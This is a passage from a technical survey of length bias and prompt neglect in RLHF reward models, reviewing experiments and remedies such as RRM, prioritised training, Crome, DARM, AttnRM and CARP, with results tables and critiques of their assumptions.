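where L is a target length fixed for each dataset. The formula doesn't contain the prompt, so this reward is entirely prompt-free. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
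| Average tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of learned-reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the measured gains. A bias towards length in the simulated annotators cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy wrote about half as many tokens as the policy trained on the learned reward and won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight samples gave longer responses but no gain. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model forced the policy to become more descriptive, because padding and repetition would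 have moved it too far. The policy also still received the prompt as input.

The experiment therefore shows that a policy can make gains of this size with a reward that ignores the prompt. The learned reward models may still have used the prompt, but this evaluation could not distinguish them from a reward that ignores it. These models date from 2023, so the figures may differ for current ones.

Singhal and colleagues also traced the length bias to the data. Always choosing the longer response agreed with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models turned these modest imbalances into strong preferences. Among eight responses to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Their confident errors came mostly from favoring longer responses.

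On Stack, the team balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy trained with it wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257. The simulated annotators preferred this policy's responses to those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, even though the reward model's accuracy had fallen from 70% to 61.9%. This is good evidence that biased data caused the long responses on Stack. Balancing worked less well on the other datasets. The WebGPT reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length fell only to 0.62.

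Another of their changes seems to bear more directly on the prompt. They added pairs in which a prompt's own rejected response is preferred to a chosen response from a different prompt. A reward model has to use the prompt to get these pairs right. With them, the correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, without any loss of accuracy. It is unclear how much of this drop came from attention to the prompt, because the added pairs also taught the model that shorter responses often win. Chosen responses were somewhat longer than rejected ones in all three datasets.

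### Length corrections that pass a test and fail in use

If a reward model gives longer responses a bonus regardless of the prompt, developers could measure that bonus and subtract it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a correction can look successful and still fail. The paper retests a published method that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length, then removes that trend from the scores. On AlpacaEval, the method cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

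That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt. Pooling can completely hide a length preference that exists within every prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 2 and 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 2.5 and 1.5. The shorter response scores one point higher under both prompts, but the correlation between length and score across all four responses is zero.

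Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in practice. After the correction, all four of the stronger reward models had a negative correlation between score and length within prompts on AlpacaEval, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On GSM8K, the same four had a positive correlation that was larger than before. The same correction therefore left the reward models favouring short responses on AlpacaEval and long responses on GSM8K. The effect on selected responses was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

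They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot, in general, show whether a correction will help. In a simplified form of their example, a reward model adds up the length, confidence and quality of a response, and only quality matters to the user. The correction removes length from the sum. If the features are normally distributed with variance 1, the average quality of the best policy's responses changes by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's responses. With β = 1, average quality rises by 0.5 if ρ is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. The corrected reward model and the test data are the same in both cases, so every test score is the same too. The proof assumes that the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting model, as they do in most benchmarks.

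Their training experiment is a cleaner test of causation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each λ of 0, 4 and 8. The penalty per token was the same for every prompt, so it acted as a prompt-free reward of known size.

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less reliably whether its answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation shifting from length to confidence, partly because a policy trained to write shorter answers will drop its hedges. Shorter answers may also have left less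 room to work out the facts, which would lower accuracy even if optimisation had not shifted to confidence.

Either way, the penalty caused the decline, because the runs with λ = 0 stayed at the starting model's level on both confidence and TriviaQA. A term that doesn't depend on the prompt can therefore damage a policy. But the λ = 0 runs used the same learned reward model, and any prompt neglect in that model did no measurable harm on these two tests.

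## Remedies that change the training data

Three methods address prompt neglect by changing the training data rather than the reward model's design. RRM adds responses borrowed from other prompts, Mao and colleagues postpone pairs that the model already ranks without the prompt, and Crome adds responses rewritten by a strong language model.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues, whose causal graph separates what the prompt calls for from artifacts of the responses, presented RRM (robust reward model) at the ICLR conference in 2025. The method shuffles the dataset twice and so gives each record two random partners. Suppose these are the three records:

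- The prompt "Explain in one sentence why the sky looks blue" has a one-sentence answer (Sky+) that annotators preferred to four paragraphs (Sky−).
- The prompt "How do I descale a kettle?" has complete instructions (Kettle+) and instructions that skip a step (Kettle−).
- The prompt "Give me a recipe for tomato pasta" has a clear recipe (Pasta+) and a vague one (Pasta−).

Six responses make 15 pairs. Under the sky prompt, one of these is the original comparison, and RRM adds the other 14:

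| Pairs under the sky prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sky+ against each kettle and pasta response | 4 | Sky+ wins |
| Sky− against each kettle and pasta response | 4 | Sky− wins |
| Kettle+ against Kettle−, and Pasta+ against Pasta− | 2 | Tie |
| Each kettle response against each pasta response | 4 | Tie |

Two rules determine the labels for these pairs, so no annotator looks at them. An on-topic response always beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses always tie, meaning the reward model should give each a 50% chance of winning. The first rule also applies to Sky−, because the team assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

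The eight on-topic wins remove the advantage of every response-only feature at once. Sky+ wins four of them under its own prompt. Each of the two shuffles also makes it the off-topic response under another prompt, where it loses to both of that prompt's own responses. Every response in the dataset therefore has four wins and four losses, whatever its length or format. If a scalar reward model gave each response the same score under every prompt, its average gap over these pairs would be zero, and its average loss could not fall below 0.693, the loss from guessing. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used a pairwise reward model, but it has the same problem on new pairs, because the text of Sky+ and Kettle+ does not indicate which of the two prompts the user wrote.

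Many of the added pairs are easy, so the team first trained an ordinary reward model, scored a random half of the added pairs with it, and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million of some 4.9 million scored pairs, which means the ordinary model was already close to the right answer on roughly two-thirds of them. The training set grew from 700,000 original pairs to 2.4 million.

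This filter also changes how length relates to preference. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, but in RRM's final data the chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. This is probably because an ordinary model that favors longer responses makes most of its mistakes when the off-topic response is longer, and the filter keeps those mistakes. RRM may therefore go beyond removing the reward for length and penalize it.

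### RRM's results

RRM raised the RewardBench average from 80.61% to 84.15% for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it. Scores rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on difficult chat and from 78.54% to 83.90% on safety, but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning and by about a point on ordinary chat. Difficult chat is the part of RewardBench most like RRM's off-topic pairs, because it includes answers to slightly different prompts. A smaller reward model built on Gemma-2-2b-it gained only 1.2 points on average, again doing better on difficult chat and worse on reasoning.

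The team also used the 9-billion-parameter reward models to train policies with DPO and to pick the best of 64 responses. ODIN, in the table below, is an earlier method that separates only length from quality. The last column gives the average response length in characters.

| Reward model | Use | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DPO | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
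| ODIN | DPO | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 8.44 | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | – | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | – | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |

Much of the DPO gain seems to come from removing the length bias. RRM improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 19 points, but ODIN, which corrects only for length, improved it by 15 and did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench. The best-of-64 result is harder to attribute to length alone, because RRM's raw win rate was 5 points higher even though its responses were 41% shorter. The ties made almost no difference to the DPO policies, so the off-topic losers probably account for most of the gain.

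In another test, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, and then to some of the candidates in best-of-N sampling. The ordinary reward model picked candidates with this opening more often than RRM did. A second test with an emoji gave the same result. RRM therefore weakens cues that nobody identified in advance, which ODIN cannot do.

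Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the tie rule. If the second record's prompt asked how to build a bomb, and its two responses were a refusal and a set of instructions, RRM would label the two responses equally good under the sky prompt. It would also reward the instructions for being on topic under the bomb prompt. The team suggests removing such pairs with a safety model or checking them with feedback from a language model. The same problem may explain part of the loss on reasoning, since an arithmetic mistake is wrong under any prompt, and a tie trains the reward model to overlook it.

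### Proposition 3.2 and the limits of off-topic pairs

A reward model can learn to spot a kettle answer under a sky prompt without learning that the user wanted one sentence. Let t(x, y) be 1 if the response is on topic and 0 if it is not, and let b(y) be a bonus between 0 and 2 that grows with length. Then consider the score

r(x, y) = t(x, y) · (10 + b(y)).

An on-topic response beats an off-topic one by at least 10, so the loss on those pairs is below 0.0001. Two off-topic responses both score 0, so they tie exactly. The score fits all 14 added pairs almost perfectly, yet it ranks the two sky answers by length alone. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning compare responses to the same prompt, and nearly all of those are on topic, so this reward model would rank them as if the prompt had not asked for one sentence.

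Proposition 3.2 appears to rule this out. It states that if a reward model trains on both the original pairs and the added ones, no causal arrow runs from the artifact (the differences between the responses that don't depend on the prompt) to the preference label. The proof assumes that the arrow exists. The label would then depend on the artifact even when you know the two responses, and even when you know how much better one response suits the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues say that this contradicts the way they built the added pairs.

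The first condition gives no contradiction for an artifact such as length. The two responses determine the difference in their lengths, so the condition holds whether or not the arrow exists.

The second condition has to hold across the whole training set, including the original pairs. Both responses in an original pair are on topic, so one suits the prompt only somewhat better than the other, whereas the gap is much larger in the added pairs, where one response is off topic. Looking only at pairs with a modest gap therefore selects the original pairs. If annotators favoured longer responses in those pairs, length still predicts the label there, and adding off-topic answers doesn't change that.

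The proposition also treats a property of the labels as a property of the model. Even if the labels were independent of length in the required sense, a model trained on a finite set of them could still use length. The proof supports only the weaker claim that a length bonus applied to every response under every prompt does not help the model fit the added pairs.

In practice, training did not produce the score above, since RRM's policies wrote much shorter answers. A general penalty on length is probably easier for a neural network to learn than a bonus that applies only to on-topic responses. But none of these experiments changes the prompt so that the order of two on-topic responses should reverse, so they are better evidence that artifacts have less influence than that the reward model reads the prompt more closely. More similar prompts would make the training task harder. Liu, Xiong and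 colleagues mention an earlier method, Contrast Instructions, that replaces the instruction with a similar one, and they list matching the artifacts of paired responses as future work.

### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues add nothing to the dataset. They use the prompt-free gap d, here the chosen response's advantage over the rejected one regardless of the prompt, to decide which pairs the reward model trains on next. Training proceeds as follows:

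1. The program draws a pair and calculates d with the reward model as it currently stands.
2. If d is below a threshold, the pair joins the next batch. Otherwise it goes back into the dataset.
3. When the batch is full, the reward model trains on it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. The program sorts all the values of d it has just calculated into two clusters, one low and one high, and finds the boundary between them.
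5. It moves the threshold a small part of the way towards that boundary.

Suppose the values are −1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 2.8 and 3.1. The low cluster has a mean of −0.43 and the high cluster a mean of 2.95, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 1.26. If the old threshold was 1.00 and has a weight of 0.9, the new threshold is 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 1.03. The threshold has to move because the scale of d changes a lot during training, but it moves slowly because the values in any one batch are noisy.

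A large positive d means the reward model already prefers the right response for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so another update would teach it little or would strengthen that preference. A negative d means the model's general preference points to the wrong response, so an update either corrects that preference or teaches the model something about the prompt. Postponed pairs can return later, when the model may score them differently. The number of returns is limited so that the program doesn't cycle through them forever.

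The method can only choose among the pairs that developers already have. If the longer response won every comparison in a dataset, the method would have no short winners to bring forward, and a score that ignores the prompt would still fit every label. RRM at least adds pairs that such a score cannot fit.

#### Results on standard data

Mao and colleagues first experimented with 1-billion-parameter models on deliberately skewed data. They then trained larger reward models on 300,000 pairs sampled from the collection that RRM had used, and separately on SHP. The table gives RewardBench averages over three runs, where 1 is a perfect score.

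| Starting model and data | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mixed data | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed data | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, and the standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.04. The table is also evidence for RRM, since a competing team reproduced its advantage over ordinary training. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mixed data, prioritised training beat RRM by 7 points on reasoning and 6 on safety, but only 3 on difficult chat.

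Mao and colleagues think their method outperforms RRM because RRM trains on mismatched pairs, which they believe disturb what the reward model learns from real preferences. Their own method uses mismatched prompts only to measure d. The pattern across sections fits this explanation, since RRM also lost accuracy on reasoning in its original experiments. But the gain could also come from training more on hard examples of any kind. A control that postponed pairs according to their total reward gap would distinguish between the two explanations, but the published comparison includes only ordinary training and RRM.

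The team picked the best of four settings for the clustering method and the threshold's weight. This selection had a limited effect, because the worst setting still averaged 0.70 on SHP with Llama 3 8B, ahead of RRM's 0.67.

To test the effect on policies, they applied reward models trained on SHP to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first four rows show AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

| Measure | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
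|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-controlled | 30.5 ± 1.6 | 39.5 ± 0.6 | 40.6 ± 1.2 |
| Best of 4, length-controlled | 33.2 ± 2.1 | 35.3 ± 1.4 | 38.5 ± 1.0 |
| Best of 32, length-controlled | 35.8 ± 1.8 | 41.1 ± 1.9 | 44.7 ± 1.7 |
| Best of 32, raw | 45.1 ± 2.0 | 44.9 ± 1.2 | 48.3 ± 0.9 |
| DPO, MT-Bench first turn | 7.83 ± 0.12 | 8.35 ± 0.15 | 8.44 ± 0.10 |
| DPO, MT-Bench second turn | 6.51 ± 0.30 | 7.46 ± 0.24 | 8.03 ± 0.26 |

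Both methods clearly beat ordinary training in DPO. In that setting, the difference between them on AlpacaEval 2 and the first turn of MT-Bench is only about as large as the variation between runs. It is larger on the second turn of MT-Bench, where the prompt includes the earlier exchange, and in best-of-N sampling.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (ICLR 2026) introduces Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling). In Crome, a strong language model, called the oracle, reads each prompt and lists the qualities that matter for answering it, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites responses to change one of those qualities and as little else as possible.

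The method creates two kinds of pairs. In a causal pair, the oracle either worsens one quality of a good response or improves one quality of a bad response, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In one example, the oracle rewrites a rejected answer about the causes of global warming twice, once to make it more accurate by explaining that darker land surfaces absorb more radiation, and once to make it more concise. Both rewrites are preferred to the original, but the first is longer than the original and the second is shorter, so no rule based on length alone fits both labels.

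In a neutral pair, two responses to one prompt appear under an unrelated prompt, and the label is a tie. For example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a Renaissance comedy, tie under a programmer's question about serial cables. For a tie with reward gap g, the loss is

−½ [log σ(g) + log σ(−g)],

which is smallest when g is zero. Crome adds this to the ordinary loss on the original and causal pairs, with equal weight. As in RRM, the team drops new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and with confidence.

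#### Which pairs involve the prompt

Only the neutral pairs show the same two responses with a second prompt. The causal pairs keep the prompt and change the response, so a reward model could in principle rank many of them without using the prompt, for instance by detecting a factual error. The model can still learn some dependence on the prompt from these pairs indirectly, because the oracle chooses the qualities separately for each prompt. For example, it might choose concision when the user requests a summary and detail when the user requests an essay.

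The neutral pairs penalise prompt neglect less than a full reversal of the preference would. Suppose a pair appears once with its own prompt and a clear winner, and once with an unrelated prompt and a tie. A reward model that ignores the prompt minimises its average loss, at 0.562, by scoring the winner 1.10 above the other response. A model that uses the prompt can reduce the loss to 0.347. Ignoring the prompt raises the loss by 0.216, compared with 0.693 for the preference reversals in data such as RPR. As in RRM, the model can also avoid this extra loss just by detecting that both responses are off topic.

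#### Results and ablations

The team trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. The table, from an earlier version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Type and training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
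| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Scalar, ordinary | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Scalar, RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Scalar, Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety and, in the pairwise models, reasoning. On difficult chat, Crome beat RRM in the pairwise comparison but did worse in the scalar one, and Crome models built on Qwen2.5 7B also did slightly worse than RRM. This suggests that Crome mainly teaches a reward model to recognise unsafe or incorrect content, which is valuable, but a model can often do it from the response alone.

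In best-of-32 sampling on RewardBench's prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred the response Crome chose 45% of the time and the one RRM chose 22% of the time, with the rest ties. The pairwise Crome model also did better than RRM on most of the altered inputs in reWordBench. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower there than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so much of Crome's advantage on altered inputs reflects its higher accuracy in general.

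The ablations compare Crome with causal pairs alone and with other kinds of ties:

- An irrelevant-prompt tie, the standard kind, changes only the prompt.
- A paraphrase tie pairs a response with a reworded version of itself under the same prompt.
- A causally aligned tie keeps the prompt and rewrites the losing response to match the winner's content while preserving its own style.

Adding any kind of tie to the causal pairs gave better results than training on the causal pairs alone. Irrelevant-prompt ties gave the best RewardBench average, while causally aligned ties gave the best result on reWordBench. Since ties that leave the prompt unchanged also help, the benefit of Crome's ties can't come entirely from changing the prompt.

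The oracle's strength also matters. When the team replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma 3 27B, Crome's average with the pairwise model fell from 87.84% to 85.15%, which roughly halved its lead over RRM. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal design adds something beyond the oracle's knowledge. That is possible, but the weaker oracle was three times the size of the model it helped to train. A fairer test would give the same oracle the same number of calls to write ordinary preference pairs.

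The team also proves that the error in estimating the value of each quality grows only slowly with the number of spurious features, assuming that every feature is either present or absent and that the oracle's edits are perfect. Real edits are imprecise, which the team lists among the method's limitations.

### What each method requires

None of the three methods needs new human annotation, but their other costs differ.

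| | RRM | Prioritised training | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new labels | Fixed rules | No new labels | Fixed rules and the oracle's edits |
| Strong language model | No | No | Yes |
| Extra scoring | Once, to filter new pairs | Throughout training | Once, to filter new pairs |
| Mismatched prompts | Used in training | Used only to measure d | Used in training |

RRM needs an ordinary reward model for its filter and then a training run on 3.4 times as many pairs. Prioritised training must score both responses under several prompts each time a pair comes up, because the reward model has changed since the last time. With eight prompts, that is 16 scores per pair instead of two. Mao and colleagues finished each run within 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Crome needs several calls to the oracle for every original pair, and its developers say this could be expensive at very large scale.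 A developer who can't afford those calls could combine the other two methods, since prioritised training can in principle run on a dataset enlarged by RRM.

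## Remedies that change the training objective

Developers can also add a term to the loss without changing the data. DARM, AttnRM, interaction distillation and CARP are meant to make the score depend more on the prompt, while DIR is meant to stop the reward model from using cues that developers have named, such as length. A reward model could stop rewarding length and still ignore the prompt, or it could respond to the prompt and still give every long answer a bonus.

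### DARM

DARM (Distribution-Aware Reward Modeling), which Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is meant to counter the effect of low-dependency data. It adds a term that increases the mutual information between the prompt and the predicted reward, given the response. With X for the prompt, Y for the response and R for the score, this quantity is

MI(X; R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y).

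The first entropy measures how unpredictable the score is given only the response. The second measures how unpredictable it is given both the response and the prompt, and it is zero because a scalar reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and response. The term therefore measures how much the score of a fixed response varies with the prompt, and it is zero for a prompt-blind model.

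The amount of shared information depends on which text is held fixed. *InfoPO* (2025) interprets DPO as maximising the information that the response and the preference label share, given the prompt. This information is large if annotators always prefer the longer response, whatever the prompt. By contrast, DARM's quantity would be zero for a reward model that had learned only to prefer longer responses.

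#### A score that varies while the preference does not

Suppose a reward model computes

r(x, y) = g(y) + c(x),

where g depends only on the response and c only on the prompt. Its scores vary with the prompt, but c(x) cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared, so no preference ever changes. The table applies three reward models to the four-paragraph and one-sentence answers about the sky, assuming that each answer is equally likely to appear under either prompt.

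| Reward model | Scores when the user wants detail (long, short) | Scores when the user wants one sentence (long, short) | MI(X; R given Y) | Preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-blind | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | No |
| g(y) + c(x) | 2, 1 | 12, 11 | 0.693 | No |
| Uses the prompt | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.693 | Yes |

The last two models both reach the maximum value of the added term, but only one would choose the short answer for the user who asked for it. An estimator affected by noise might even favour the wrong model, since a change of 10 in the score is easier to detect than a change of 1.

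Liu, Zhang and colleagues define DARM's term on the predicted reward, not on the reward gap, so it does not rule out a reward of the form g(y) + c(x), where g(y) depends only on the response and c(x) only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't rule it out either, since c(x) has no effect on that loss. A model could therefore satisfy DARM's term by learning a different c(x) for each prompt, without increasing the Bradley-Terry loss.

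DARM models may not behave this way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the models were more accurate and consistent than strong baselines on both familiar and out-of-distribution data, and produced better-aligned policies. Adding c(x) to a score cannot change its accuracy on pairs, so if the new term caused the gain in accuracy, it must also have changed the reward gaps.

Applying the term to preferences would close the loophole. The term would then be MI(X; W | Y₁, Y₂), where W is the reward model's random choice between two responses, with probability σ(gap). For g(y) + c(x), the gap is 1 under both prompts, so the choice carries no information about the prompt and the term is zero. For the model that uses the prompt, the probability of choosing the long answer is 0.73 under one prompt and 0.27 under the other, and the term is 0.11.

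Even this version would reward a model for reversing its preferences in the wrong direction. The label reversals by Wang, Zhao and colleagues showed that, for personalised reward models, depending on the prompt is not enough. The model still has to learn from the labels when to change its preference.

Any method of this kind also has to find alternative prompts. Once the response is known, the score can't carry more information about the prompt than the prompt's remaining uncertainty, H(X | Y). Mao and colleagues observe that different records typically contain different response pairs, so knowing the response usually identifies the prompt. H(X | Y) is then close to zero, and so is the conditional mutual information of every reward model, however well it uses the prompt. To get a useful signal, developers have to pair responses with prompts they didn't come from, or pool similar responses.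 Unrelated prompts have the same weakness as RRM's off-topic pairs, because the model can satisfy the term by detecting that the response is about something else.

### AttnRM and interaction distillation

Dou and colleagues, who found that deleting most of the prompt hardly lowered a reward model's accuracy, built AttnRM to make the model attend to the parts of the prompt that matter. They split each prompt into segments of equal length and ask a language model which ones contain information needed to judge the response. In the laptop conversation, these would include the turn in which the user mentions office work. Training then adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

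loss = −log σ(gap) − (β/2)(Z_w + Z_l) + (γ/2)(J_w + J_l).

Z is the average strength of the final token's attention to the relevant segments, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread over their tokens. The subscripts refer to the chosen and rejected responses. Dou and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2. They added J because a model can otherwise raise Z by attending heavily to a few tokens that happen to be useful in the training set.

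The published formula for Z leaves a loophole similar to c(x). A transformer converts each token's raw value into a share of attention, and raising every raw value by the same amount leaves the shares unchanged. Dou and colleagues describe Z in words as the attention after this conversion, but their formula uses the raw values. A model trained on the formula as printed could therefore raise Z without attending more closely to the prompt. They report that AttnRM's attention to the prompt did increase, so it seems not to have relied entirely on this loophole.

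More attention to the prompt doesn't guarantee that preferences depend on it. In a decoder-only model, the prompt's tokens come before the response and cannot contain information from it, so they add a weighted summary of the prompt to the final token. If the weights are the same for both responses, so is the summary, and it affects the gap only if later computation combines it with information about the response. Otherwise it acts like c(x). The evenness term may make the weights for the two responses more similar.

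#### AttnRM's results

Dou and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and used them to train policies with PPO. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the AttnRM policy. WARM combines several reward models and LSAM augments the training data.

| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 68 / 13 / 19 | 38 / 37 / 25 | 91 / 5 / 4 |
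| PPO with ordinary reward model | 36 / 44 / 20 | 38 / 40 / 22 | 62 / 9 / 29 |
| PPO with WARM | 29 / 53 / 18 | 24 / 58 / 18 | 47 / 11 / 42 |
| PPO with LSAM | 33 / 46 / 21 | 19 / 67 / 14 | 50 / 8 / 42 |

They emphasise the result on summaries, which require close attention to the source text. But much of the difference between tasks comes from the number of ties. With ties excluded, AttnRM beat the ordinary reward model 68% of the time on summaries, 64% on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness. On three sets of out-of-distribution prompts, the policy trained with AttnRM won 27% to 44% of comparisons with the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and lost 17% to 21%.

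The gains in reward model accuracy are smaller. After training on HH-RLHF, AttnRM averaged 60.74% on four out-of-distribution tests, compared with 58.80% for the ordinary model and 60.05% for WARM. On one of these tests, SHP, AttnRM scored 53.97%, not far above guessing. WARM does nothing specific to the prompt, so its similar improvement suggests that a gain this size is weak evidence of better prompt use.

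The ablations are more informative. They give the win rate against the ordinary reward model, leaving out ties.

| Version of AttnRM | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness term only | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Strength term only | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Both terms, whole prompt | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Both terms, segments marked by Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Both terms, segments marked by GPT-4o | 63.8% | 65.1% |

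Most of the gain on new prompts appears when the reward model attends more strongly to the prompt, even without a language model to mark segments. On familiar prompts, marking the segments adds about five or six points. A relatively small language model is nearly as useful for marking segments as GPT-4o, so the method does not seem to need a much stronger model.

#### Interaction distillation

Zang, who blames part of the problem on the one-way attention of decoder-only models, uses a second model as a teacher. The teacher is DeBERTa-large, a smaller language model in which each token can attend to those before and after it. It reads the chosen and rejected responses together, each with the prompt. Training adds a penalty for differences between the teacher's attention pattern and a simulated two-way pattern computed from the reward model's last layer. With GPT-4o as the judge and ties excluded,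 policies trained with the resulting reward model beat those trained with an ordinary one 60.7% of the time on helpfulness, 65.6% on harmlessness and 62.0% on summaries. The average win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness fell by 8.3 points without the part of the penalty that covers attention within each prompt and response, and by 2.4 points without the part that covers attention between the two responses. Zang takes this as a sign that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing the responses token by token, although the first part also covers attention within the response. The reward model's attention is still one-way when it scores a response, so the teacher can influence which earlier tokens it attends to but cannot give it access to later ones.

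### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

CARP is the method of Lu and colleagues, whose decoder reconstructs the prompt's representation from the response. It trains the decoder in three steps:

1. It collects four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. What these responses share is likely to reflect the prompt, while their style varies.
2. It passes each response through Llama 3 8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the model's internal representation using a small number of active features. It keeps the 192 strongest.
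3. It fits a linear function that predicts the prompt's internal representation from these features.

Write x for the prompt's representation and D(y) for the prediction from response y. The semantic alignment score is the squared error,

s(x, y) = ‖D(y) − x‖²,

so a lower score means a closer match. Expanding the square shows how it fares on the g(y) + c(x) test:

s(x, y) = ‖D(y)‖² − 2 D(y)·x + ‖x‖².

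The first term depends only on the response. The last depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The middle term depends on both, so this score can reverse its ranking when the prompt changes. Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for a prompt that asks for one sentence and −1 for a prompt that asks for detail, and the decoder predicts 0.5 from the short answer and −0.5 from the long one. The short answer's error is then 0.25 under the first prompt and 2.25 under the second, while the long answer's errors are 2.25 and 0.25.

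It is less certain that the real decoder can do this. Both answers show that the user asked about the sky, so the ranking would depend on whether the decoder could also infer that the user asked for brevity.

#### The theory

Lu and colleagues' first theorem relies on their additive split between the user's intention and artifacts independent of the prompt. Given that split and enough data, the decoder's parameters come close to those of an ideal decoder that uses only the intention. The remaining error depends on how often artifacts change which features rank among the strongest.

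The second theorem bounds the gap between the decoder's prediction for a new response and the ideal prediction. Part of this bound grows with the strength of the artifacts and the number of features, and it does not shrink as the training set grows. The theorem therefore guarantees that artifacts have little influence only if they are already weak. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because style often depends on the prompt. Formal requests tend to get formal replies, so a decoder could learn to treat formality as a clue to what the user asked.

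#### How the decoder affects training

The decoder is fixed before reward model training begins. Its scores then enter the loss as

−log σ(gap + k[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)]).

If the chosen response matches the prompt better, the added term is negative and the reward model has to produce a larger gap to get the same loss. If the rejected response matches better, the added term is positive and the pair has less influence on training. When the rejected response matches better by more than a threshold, the program drops the added term and uses the ordinary loss.

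The published settings make this close to an on-off switch. For the 9-billion-parameter model, k is 64,000 and the threshold is 0.005. When a pair has a reward gap of 2, the ordinary loss gives an update of strength 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of only 0.0005 between the two errors adds or subtracts 32 inside the brackets, which raises the strength to almost 1 if the chosen response matches better and lowers it to almost 0 if it matches slightly worse. CARP therefore mostly selects training pairs once the term becomes active, after the first of two epochs. Lu and colleagues did not compare it with discarding the pairs whose updates it reduces to almost zero, so it is unclear how much the rest of the method contributes.

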